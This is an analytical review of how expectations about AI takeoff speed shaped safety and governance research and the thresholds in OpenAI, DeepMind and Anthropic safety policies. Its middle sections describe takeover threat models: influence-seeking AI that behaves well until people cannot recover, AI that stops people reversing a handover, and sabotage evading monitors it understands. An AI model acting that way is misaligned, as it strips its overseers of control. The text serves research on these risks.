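Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's Center for the Governance of AI, set out to make the politics of the transition a field of research. *AI governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set an agenda that covered lost jobs, inequality, privacy and national security as well as safety and misuse. It divided the subject into what is technically possible, how firms and states will compete over AI, and what good institutions would look like. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) defined governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms and laws. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, that he might dismiss such disputes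 as ordinary politics.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) described three perspectives on the danger. The superintelligence perspective focuses on one or a few agents far more capable than people, and he thought it most useful for scenarios with a fast takeoff. The ecology perspective covers a wide variety of AI systems, some agents and others more like services or corporations. Hanson's ems and Drexler's services are both examples. From the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and even unremarkable systems can change wages, surveillance and the balance of military power.

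With many systems and many owners, it is often hard to find anyone at fault. Dafoe drew a comparison with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, although no engineer could have prevented these by designing a better engine. He called such dangers structural risks, to distinguish them from accidents and misuse. For example, AI that analyses satellite images and undersea sensors might make a country's nuclear weapons easier to find. Its leaders might then fear losing the weapons in a surprise attack and become more willing to use them first, even if every AI system involved had worked as intended.

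Dafoe also extended the idea of a race in which developers cut corners on safety. If competitors gain an advantage by giving up safety, they may also gain one by giving up privacy, equality or anything else people value. He called this value erosion. Making each AI safer would not stop it, because the pressure comes from the competition.

Dafoe wrote that the more someone expects a rapidly self-improving machine to gain a decisive advantage soon, the more they should concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups likely to build the machine. He thought someone more concerned with the other two perspectives should study a wider range of institutions, with help from social scientists. He recommended a broad portfolio because he was unsure which perspective would matter most. This is unusually clear evidence that a leading researcher thought beliefs about takeoff should guide the choice of problems,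 though it does not show how often they did.

Dafoe also doubted the value of detailed plans. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the outcome of the attempt to put them under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, misunderstandings and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of governance research came from benefits other than its written answers, such as training experts whom leaders would trust. Those experts can help only if the transition leaves leaders enough time to consult them, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the main problem solved before takeoff began.

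### Failure in an economy full of AI

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways people could lose control without any project first gaining a decisive advantage. He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are not. A program can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the votes, but it cannot learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would be good for Bob. Police can measure reported crimes much more easily than actual crimes, and a powerful AI might reduce the reports by discouraging complaints.

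At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the economy grows more complicated, they need AI to find the failures, and that AI also learns by pursuing something measurable. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind the others. Christiano called this outcome "going out with a whimper".

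The second failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Training could favour them by accident because, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would behave well as long as that served their plans. Years later, a war or a serious cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail. Others would then face unfamiliar conditions, and the influence-seekers might stop cooperating once they detected that people could not recover. A takeoff that was soft by Vinge's definition could therefore end as abruptly as a hard one.

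Christiano noted that handling small failures well could make this worse, because people who catch every minor incident may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to mount a serious response. He thought a fast takeoff would produce basically the same problems inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

He also gave a reason to doubt Drexler's safeguards. Once influence-seeking systems exist, an economy of many interacting programs gives them more opportunities, and the AI systems that check for them may have the same faults. Five checkers that each miss a tenth of all dangerous designs would all miss the same design only once in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but they might all miss the same tenth if they learned from the same data by the same method. Drexler relied on diversity among AI systems, which developers would have to create deliberately if they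 all found the same methods cheapest.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has studied failures that arise from interactions among many systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument in its survey of related work. In 2020 Critch and David Krueger urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems acting at once. Three years later, Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate their operations to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster too. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

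In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand over the Earth in this way and die out as a result. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. These are one researcher's personal estimates, but they show that someone can be very pessimistic without expecting a sudden takeover.

### How people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit and his colleagues, one of whom was Krueger, extended the argument from companies to culture and government. They start from the observation that these institutions serve people partly because they need them. Labour had received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers accounted for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, the process could run as follows:

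1. AI does more kinds of work better or more cheaply than people. Firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose business to firms that do not.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income. People have less to spend relative to everyone else, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers. They can also replace police and soldiers, who might have refused to fire on a crowd.
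4. People can still vote, strike and protest, but a strike no longer stops production. AI systems supply much of the news that voters read and much of the advice that politicians follow.
5. Companies spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising in favour of further automation, which strengthens every earlier step.
6. People eventually control too few resources to reverse the process, and perhaps too few to feed themselves.

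No AI has to deceive its makers or disobey them at any stage. Each could do exactly what its owner asked.

The loss might be hard to notice because people could be getting richer. In a hypothetical economy, people receive 60 of a total income of 100. Total income then grows to 10,000 while theirs doubles to 120. They can buy twice as many manufactured goods if the prices of those goods stay the same, but their share of income has fallen from 60 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If the price of land rises in line with total income, they can buy a fiftieth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities.

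Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and his colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Owning shares might not protect people either. The survey cites Beren Millidge, who noted that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

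Drexler had expected people to keep the most important decisions. He thought a general or a trader might have to let a machine make split-second choices, but that strategic decisions leave time for people to compare advice, so competition gives them little reason to hand those decisions over. Kulveit and his colleagues expect companies to come under pressure to delegate investment and planning as well. Even if people keep the formal right to decide, it may mean little when a politician relies on AI to propose a law, draft it and explain existing law.

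The argument assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at almost everything and that competition will be strong enough that nobody can risk holding back. It doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or disobedient AI. The assumption about competition is the more doubtful one. If every person had a capable and loyal AI adviser, millions of advisers might notice the danger and help their users act together. Kulveit and his colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposed remedies, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

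"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes a research programme very different from MIRI's. It recommends that statisticians measure AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. It also suggests tracking how complicated laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. It calls for rules that require human oversight and for taxes on AI revenue, but treats most such limits as temporary, because companies and countries gain more from evading a limit the more it costs them. Its longer-term goal is a theory of how to align a whole civilisation of people and machines.

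### Harms that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual danger, which ends in collapse rather than in a prosperous economy that has stopped serving people. It contrasts decisive risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Greenhouse gases work in a similar way, since no single emission does much damage.

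Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes others worse. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, governments respond with more of it, and trust declines further. A cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived might then cause this one to collapse.

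This account requires neither superintelligence nor a sudden takeover. It also makes problems such as privacy and discrimination relevant to human survival, which people who worry about extinction have often treated as a separate subject. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80 per cent of research collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. However, Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical threshold lies, so it is difficult to tell a society approaching collapse from one with several serious but manageable problems. The argument also needs an explanation of why the collapse would be permanent, since societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and depressions.

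### Whether slow harms leave time for correction

Some researchers who expect a slow transition think it will be much safer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate species with its own aims. They offer the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. In slides on the work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

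Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them, each of which proceeds at its own pace. A program might diagnose a disease better than doctors in a test this year, but hospitals would still have to satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise their staff. The forecast is mainly about what happens outside laboratories, so rapid progress inside them does not refute it. It would be seriously weakened if organisations started handing over important work as soon as the technology allowed.

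In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning that societies should prepare to absorb shocks and adapt. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, which would include much of what worries Kasirzadeh. They disagree with Kulveit and his colleagues mostly about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow-moving organisations as a brake on AI, while Kulveit and his colleagues expect faster competitors to replace those organisations.

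Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people who saw their livelihoods disappearing would organise, form coalitions and demand new policies. The objection is strongest against forecasts that simply extend current trends. It is less fair to Kulveit and his colleagues, who address why people would not notice and coordinate. They argue that companies and governments would be influencing what people believe and can do.

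Opposition might not be peaceful or successful either. Jedlička expects that AI's path could branch, reverse or change suddenly, and he suggests that the expectation of superintelligence might cause social upheaval before any such machine exists. A crisis could therefore begin while the technology was still improving smoothly, and anyone relying on a soft takeoff for time to negotiate would have to negotiate during that crisis.

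People also have limited time to correct problems during a gradual transition. In his interview with Filan, Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people could no longer reverse the decision, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI system could stop them from trying. They would therefore have to act after recognising a problem but before losing the power to correct it, and a longer transition might not give them more time to do so. In a twenty-year transition, they might recognise the problem in year twelve, two years after losing that power. In a five-year transition, they would have three years to respond if they recognised it after one year and kept that power until the fourth.

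## How AI companies' safety plans treat the speed of takeoff

The largest AI companies plan to correct problems as they find them, by testing or releasing one model and applying what they learn to the next. This works only if each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over, and if people have time to learn them before the next model arrives. The companies' safety plans therefore depend on an assumption about takeoff, which some of the plans state openly.

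### OpenAI's argument for starting early

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained this approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one because people would have time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and pass laws. OpenAI would therefore practise iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger systems and learning from how people used each one. Altman hoped this would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which Yudkowsky considered unavoidable.

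Altman also had a view on when takeoff should begin. In a passage that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reprints, he sorted the possible futures by whether AGI came early or late and whether takeoff was slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff was the "safest quadrant". In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders who did not fully accept this view reconstructed the case for it:

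1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or discontinuous one. Governments have time to respond, and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. Only a few companies, all of them Western, are at the frontier, so they could more easily agree to slow down. There is also less of a computing overhang that could make progress jump.
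3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and legislators can respond to dangers they can see.
4. It is therefore worth reaching AGI sooner if that makes takeoff last longer.

People who hoped for a soft takeoff had long accepted the first step. With the second and third steps, that hope becomes a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky had also argued that growing computing power was a reason to build AI soon, but he wanted to finish a safe design before takeoff, while OpenAI expected to do much of the safety work during it.

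A reader of the reconstruction guessed that a pause in AI development would add six months before takeoff but take away three months during it, when AI was more capable. He assumed that algorithms and chips contribute about equally to progress, and that a pause would hold back the algorithms while the chips kept improving. On that estimate, pausing is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the three lost months worth thirty months before takeoff.

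The three months are the doubtful part of this calculation, because hurrying lengthens takeoff only if the supply of chips determines how long it lasts. If progress becomes fast because AI is improving its own algorithms, starting earlier brings the fast period forward without lengthening it, so people lose six months and gain no extra time during takeoff. A third reader objected that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology, so a company can't just choose a slow takeoff. Altman expected that even a transition that started slowly would go "pretty quickly in the final stages", when extra time would be most useful.

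Commercial success can also weaken the second step. When a product is popular, other companies see how much money there is to make, and the more companies there are at the frontier, the harder it is for them to agree to slow down. Using all the available chips also doesn't eliminate the overhang. A company that uses a fifth of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers could multiply its research computing by five in a day if it stopped serving them.

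OpenAI also planned to use AI to evaluate other AI systems and eventually to suggest better alignment methods. In the reconstruction, the case for this plan is that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, so a fairly weak and safe assistant might be enough. One reader doubted that people could still check the work once the AI was smarter than they were. Continuous progress helps here only if the last assistant that people can check is good enough to help them check the next one.

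Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* questioned whether OpenAI would keep its promises. It compared Altman's statement to an imagined one from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if releasing models became too dangerous, but it left itself to decide when that had happened.

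OpenAI later applied the same thinking to its 2019 decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early language model. It had feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to regard the delay as "outsized caution" that resulted from seeing AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release had already been a form of iterative deployment. Brundage has the better case, because OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months and its stated worry about abusive text did not depend on any view of takeoff.

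### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2025, includes "approximate continuity" among the assumptions behind its research programme. The assumption is that AI's general abilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

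Takeoff could be short or long under this assumption of continuous progress. If automated research cut the time between one model and a slightly better one from two years to a month, progress would be just as continuous, but researchers would have only a month to study each model.

Shah and his colleagues considered such an acceleration plausible. They warned that people might then have very little time to notice problems and respond, and that AI might have to do more of the safety work. The programme therefore allows for something like Good's intelligence explosion, provided it proceeds in small steps.

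The small steps matter because Shah and his colleagues favour methods that developers can add to existing training processes and test on existing models. One is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they could not judge alone, much as in Christiano's iterated amplification. Another is monitoring a model and restricting its access, in case its training has given it bad goals. If a monitor catches 99 of 100 sabotage attempts by today's model, that is good evidence of how well it would work on a slightly more capable model, but poor evidence of how well it would work on one that can figure out how the monitor operates.

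However, research effort is one of the inputs, and it may not grow gradually. If a company replaced 2,000 researchers with 200,000 copies of a model that could do their work, its research effort might grow enormously in a week. AI's abilities could then increase sharply within months without violating the assumption of approximate continuity. The assumption is therefore least reassuring in the accelerating scenario that Shah and his colleagues took seriously.

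### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also have policies that call for stronger precautions when AI reaches specified levels of ability. All three include thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research, which brings the old concern about recursive self-improvement into plans for gradual progress. The table covers OpenAI's version from April 2025, DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

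| Threshold | What meets it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
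| DeepMind, acceleration | People have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
| DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with still stronger security |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or its research doubles the pace of AI progress | Better security and monitoring, alignment tests and an externally reviewed report |

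Anthropic's threshold has changed most. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive independently with a "checkpoint", and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. The company was concerned that such AI might improve faster than people could evaluate it. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into a lower level, for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher level, for AI that dramatically accelerated progress.

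Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace the entire research staff or whether automation has doubled the overall pace of AI progress.

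Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In the Anthropic policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

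In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a simple economic model to estimate how much more research labour this would take. In the model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimated that it would take four to nine times as much labour at the start and perhaps ten times later, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. If AI made every researcher only five times as productive, overall progress in the model would be about 1.6 times its normal speed, below Anthropic's threshold.

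The July 2026 version also excludes a case that many people would call self-improvement. AI might keep progress at a constant speed when it would otherwise have slowed to a quarter of that speed because new ideas were becoming harder to find. Progress would then be four times as fast as it would be without AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that a constant pace might well continue, and it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

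Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing a doubling or forecasting one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast gives more warning than waiting for results, but Anthropic has not published enough of the forecast for outsiders to check it.

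OpenAI's threshold has become more specific. Its first framework, from December 2023, grouped AI research with self-replication under "model autonomy", while the 2025 version has a separate category for self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. One part of the Critical threshold, producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, would take a long time to confirm. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that pace, so three months would produce about three generations before the company could be sure the acceleration had lasted. Any earlier warning would have to come from the other part of the threshold, a superhuman research scientist.

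DeepMind's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research became less numerical. In May 2024, the lower threshold gave the example of AI that made algorithms improve three times as fast. The higher one was full automation of AI research, cheap enough to allow "hyperbolic growth", which approaches infinity within a finite time. In February 2025, the example for the lower threshold was progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. By September, DeepMind had replaced this number with the word "substantially".

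### When abilities jump between two evaluations

Anthropic's first policy used a safety margin to deal with jumps in ability. The company would evaluate its models each time effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It would design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If abilities grew smoothly, a model that had just passed would still be below the dangerous level at the next evaluation.

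In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed all its tests around this margin and could not predict the margin confidently. It thought the resulting risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and it dropped the sixfold figure. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after a model's initial training from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. Testing less often but more carefully is reasonable in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the results may come too late.

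Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or bad goals than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Once AI progress has doubled in speed, 30 days will bring as much progress as 60 did before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument that the risk is low.

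The present policy does not require Anthropic to stop whenever it crosses the research threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 was stricter about models that needed stronger safeguards. It allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if its abilities were well below the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, though temporary measures could fill a gap. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must delay development in two situations:

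- It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It must then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. It explains that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Yudkowsky had accepted the same limit on his controlled ascent in 2001. Under either rule, a company whose AI jumped in ability while a careless rival was a month behind would not have to pause.

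OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a High threshold. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company intends to release it. If a model jumped straight to Critical in self-improvement, OpenAI would have to stop developing it. But the company would already have the model, and a model that could do superhuman research might be dangerous before anyone had finished testing it.

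In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a new model, a conclusion it had reached the previous night. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The announcement shows that the company could recognise a possible jump in ability and disclose it quickly, but only after it had built the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

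DeepMind relies on early-warning tests with an alert level set below the dangerous one. In 2024 it aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training, but later versions of its plan leave more to judgement. When a model reaches the alert level, DeepMind plans how to deal with it. Since September 2025 it has also reviewed the case for safety before large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. This matters if capabilities jump suddenly, because automated research could begin long before a public release. But if a model passed both levels between two tests, DeepMind would have to prepare its response after the model had already become dangerous.

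More frequent tests would shorten these gaps, but a limit on the pace of development would give people more time to act on the results. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI's abilities. Anthropic has since begun work on its own policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research. Like Vinge's proposal to aim for a soft takeoff, this approach assumes that people can influence the speed of development. A cap would work only if the leading developers all accepted it and could measure one another's progress.

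## Which research the framing favoured and which it left out

Views about takeoff appear in work from SIAI's plans for a seed AI to the thresholds in today's safety policies, but researchers did not always choose their problems because of those views. The table lists each agenda's answers to the four takeoff questions, with "not stated" where its main documents take no position.

| Agenda | Speed | Continuity | Concentration | Warning | Problems chosen | Set aside |
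| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIAI, 2000–2005 | Weeks or hours | Runaway past a threshold | One AI | Little or none | Goals that survive self-modification | Regulation, rival AIs |
| Hibbard, 2003–2005 | Years or decades | Gradual | Many owners | Public alarm comes first | Learned values, inspections | Takeoffs too fast for governments |
| Hanson, 2008–2013 | Economy doubles in weeks or months | Many small advances | Many firms | A few years | Liability, prediction markets, property law | The goals of one dominant AI |
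| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably minutes to years | Jump possible | One project if takeoff is fast | Perhaps little | Control of a superintelligence | Law and trade as means of control |
| MIRI, 2013–2017 | Not stated | Early tests may mislead | Studies one agent | Not stated | Self-trust, decision theory, corrigibility | Institutions and, until 2016, machine learning |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Accidents in machine learning | Extreme scenarios |
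| Christiano, 2016–2021 | A few years | Mostly smooth | Many projects | Visible in the economy | Training methods for machine learning | Entirely new kinds of AI |
| Drexler, 2019 | Possibly very fast | Step by step | Many services | Accidents come early | Restricting and checking services | An agent's trust in its successor |
| Dafoe, 2018–2020 | Open | Open | Open | Time to consult experts | Institutions, structural risks | Detailed blueprints |
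| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Gradual | No jump needed | Many firms and states | Visible but hard to interpret | Human influence over institutions | AI that disobeys |
| Company plans, 2023–2026 | Slow, perhaps faster later | Roughly continuous | Several companies | Tests of each model | Oversight, monitoring, thresholds | A full solution before takeoff |

"Hard" and "soft" takeoff refer to speed, but the speed researchers expected is a poor predictor of which problems they worked on. Hanson thought the economy might double within weeks, and Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace of automated research, yet both worked on problems usually associated with a soft takeoff. Whether researchers expected one powerful system or many is a better predictor. SIAI, MIRI and Bostrom focused on the goals of a single powerful system, while Hanson, Drexler and Kulveit's group expected many systems and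 studied how to manage them. Christiano is a partial exception, since he expected many projects but spent much of his effort on how to train one model well.

People who expected a single winner still had reason to study politics. If the first project to finish wins everything, it matters a great deal who finishes first and how much they hurry. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race between developers in 2013, and Bostrom later examined, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, whether developers should share their source code, data, safety techniques and goals. He judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the later ones complex. But belief in a single winner discouraged political research on how laws and markets could restrain AI after takeoff.

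Continuity has more to do with research method. In *takes on takeoff*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao listed reasons to care about a jump in ability, and gave the most weight to the risk that safety methods which work before the jump will fail after it. A jump also breaks any method in which one system supervises a slightly more capable one. Researchers who expect a jump therefore have a reason to prefer theory, while those who expect small steps can learn more from today's models. Gao added that steady growth in computing power can still produce a sudden change in what a system does, so the worry partly remains even if inputs grow gradually, as the companies assume.

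Some choices had little to do with takeoff. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), expected a soft takeoff in which many sectors of society would adapt together. He still wrote about a rogue AI colonising the galaxy, because his main concern was how much suffering the future would contain. MIRI turned to policy in 2024 because it had lost hope in its research, not because its view of takeoff had changed.

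The table also exaggerates the importance of takeoff, since most of these agendas were included because their authors wrote about it. A researcher who never considered takeoff would be missing from the table.

### Counting papers and people

Surveys of the whole literature give a less selective picture. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared six published lists of research problems: two from MIRI and one each from OpenAI, DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. They inferred the priorities of three more groups from recent papers.

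MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind all wanted to know how to give an AI the right goals, and MIRI and DeepMind also studied whether it would keep them and accept correction. Only the Future of Life Institute's list covered the legal, economic, political and military consequences of general AI. Everitt and colleagues noted that problems involving many AI systems had received comparatively little attention.

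MIRI's main interests therefore overlapped with those of a machine learning company. Belief in a hard takeoff is harder to blame for the omission of social consequences. *Concrete Problems*, which the review counts as OpenAI's list, took no position on takeoff, and the Berkeley list had almost nothing to do with general AI, yet neither covered those consequences. A simpler explanation is that computer scientists wrote these lists to describe technical problems.

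Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected articles on alignment and had an algorithm sort them into five groups. They identified one group, "alignment foundations", as the historical origin of the field, which fits the early prominence of MIRI's mathematics. But they counted fewer than 20 articles a year around 2017. At that rate, four papers from one team would have made up at least a fifth of a year's output.

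*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 peer-reviewed papers and concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering and a much broader subject than existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large academic indexes in November 2023 and followed the references of 11 influential papers, which gave them nearly 2,800 candidates. They sorted the papers they selected into eight kinds of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as errors in the labels of training data. The smallest group included self-modification, resistance to correction and direct discussion of existential risk.

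The search method partly explains this result. To appear in the indexed search, a paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a standard term in machine learning for methods that tolerate noise, so the search was bound to find many papers about noise. The search also excluded the forums where people had argued about seed AI and foom, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged as a limitation.

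*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. It reached the safety total by adding papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI and FHI, to its collection. Recursive self-improvement appeared almost only in the safety papers, while algorithmic management of workers and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers.

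The oldest concern of the hard-takeoff tradition thus still distinguishes AI safety from the neighbouring field, but it isn't the main subject of safety research. The largest category was faulty design and evaluation, including models that fit their training data too closely and benchmarks that measure the wrong thing. One of the two researchers classified all the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the categories reflect how authors presented their work and how one reader understood it.

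Collaboration is similarly divided. Roytburg and Miller reported that more than 80 per cent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, based on 6,442 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and only 609 as mixed. But 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers had worked on both, so individuals are less divided than one might infer from the 80 per cent figure.

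Headcounts are also better evidence about the present than about the past. By a rough count of known organisations in 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 put the figures at 300 and 100, though part of the increase comes from counting more organisations. Groups devoted mainly to agent foundations employed only about eight of the 600.

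The 2025 count is of little use for the years before 2015 because it assigns each organisation its 2025 staff numbers for every year since its founding. It therefore lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. The method implies about 50 technical researchers across the field in 2015, whereas one person who was there remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI.

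The field was so small that its composition depended on a few decisions. If ten of thirty researchers worked at MIRI, its decision to concentrate on mathematics would have shifted a third of the field. Grant totals are no better than headcounts as evidence for this period, since Open Philanthropy's two large grants to MIRI, totalling $4.25 million, came in 2016 and 2017. Written arguments are better evidence for the early years than any statistic.

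### How beliefs and problems travelled together

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is a sociological study of how people enter the field and learn what matters in it. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examines four places where that community produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company to work on AI risk.

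A student may encounter the forecast of a fast takeoff and the research problems in the same book. If she later expects a fast takeoff and works on the control problem, she may never have derived one from the other. So even if a survey found a strong correlation between researchers' takeoff views and their subjects, it would not show that the views determined the subjects.

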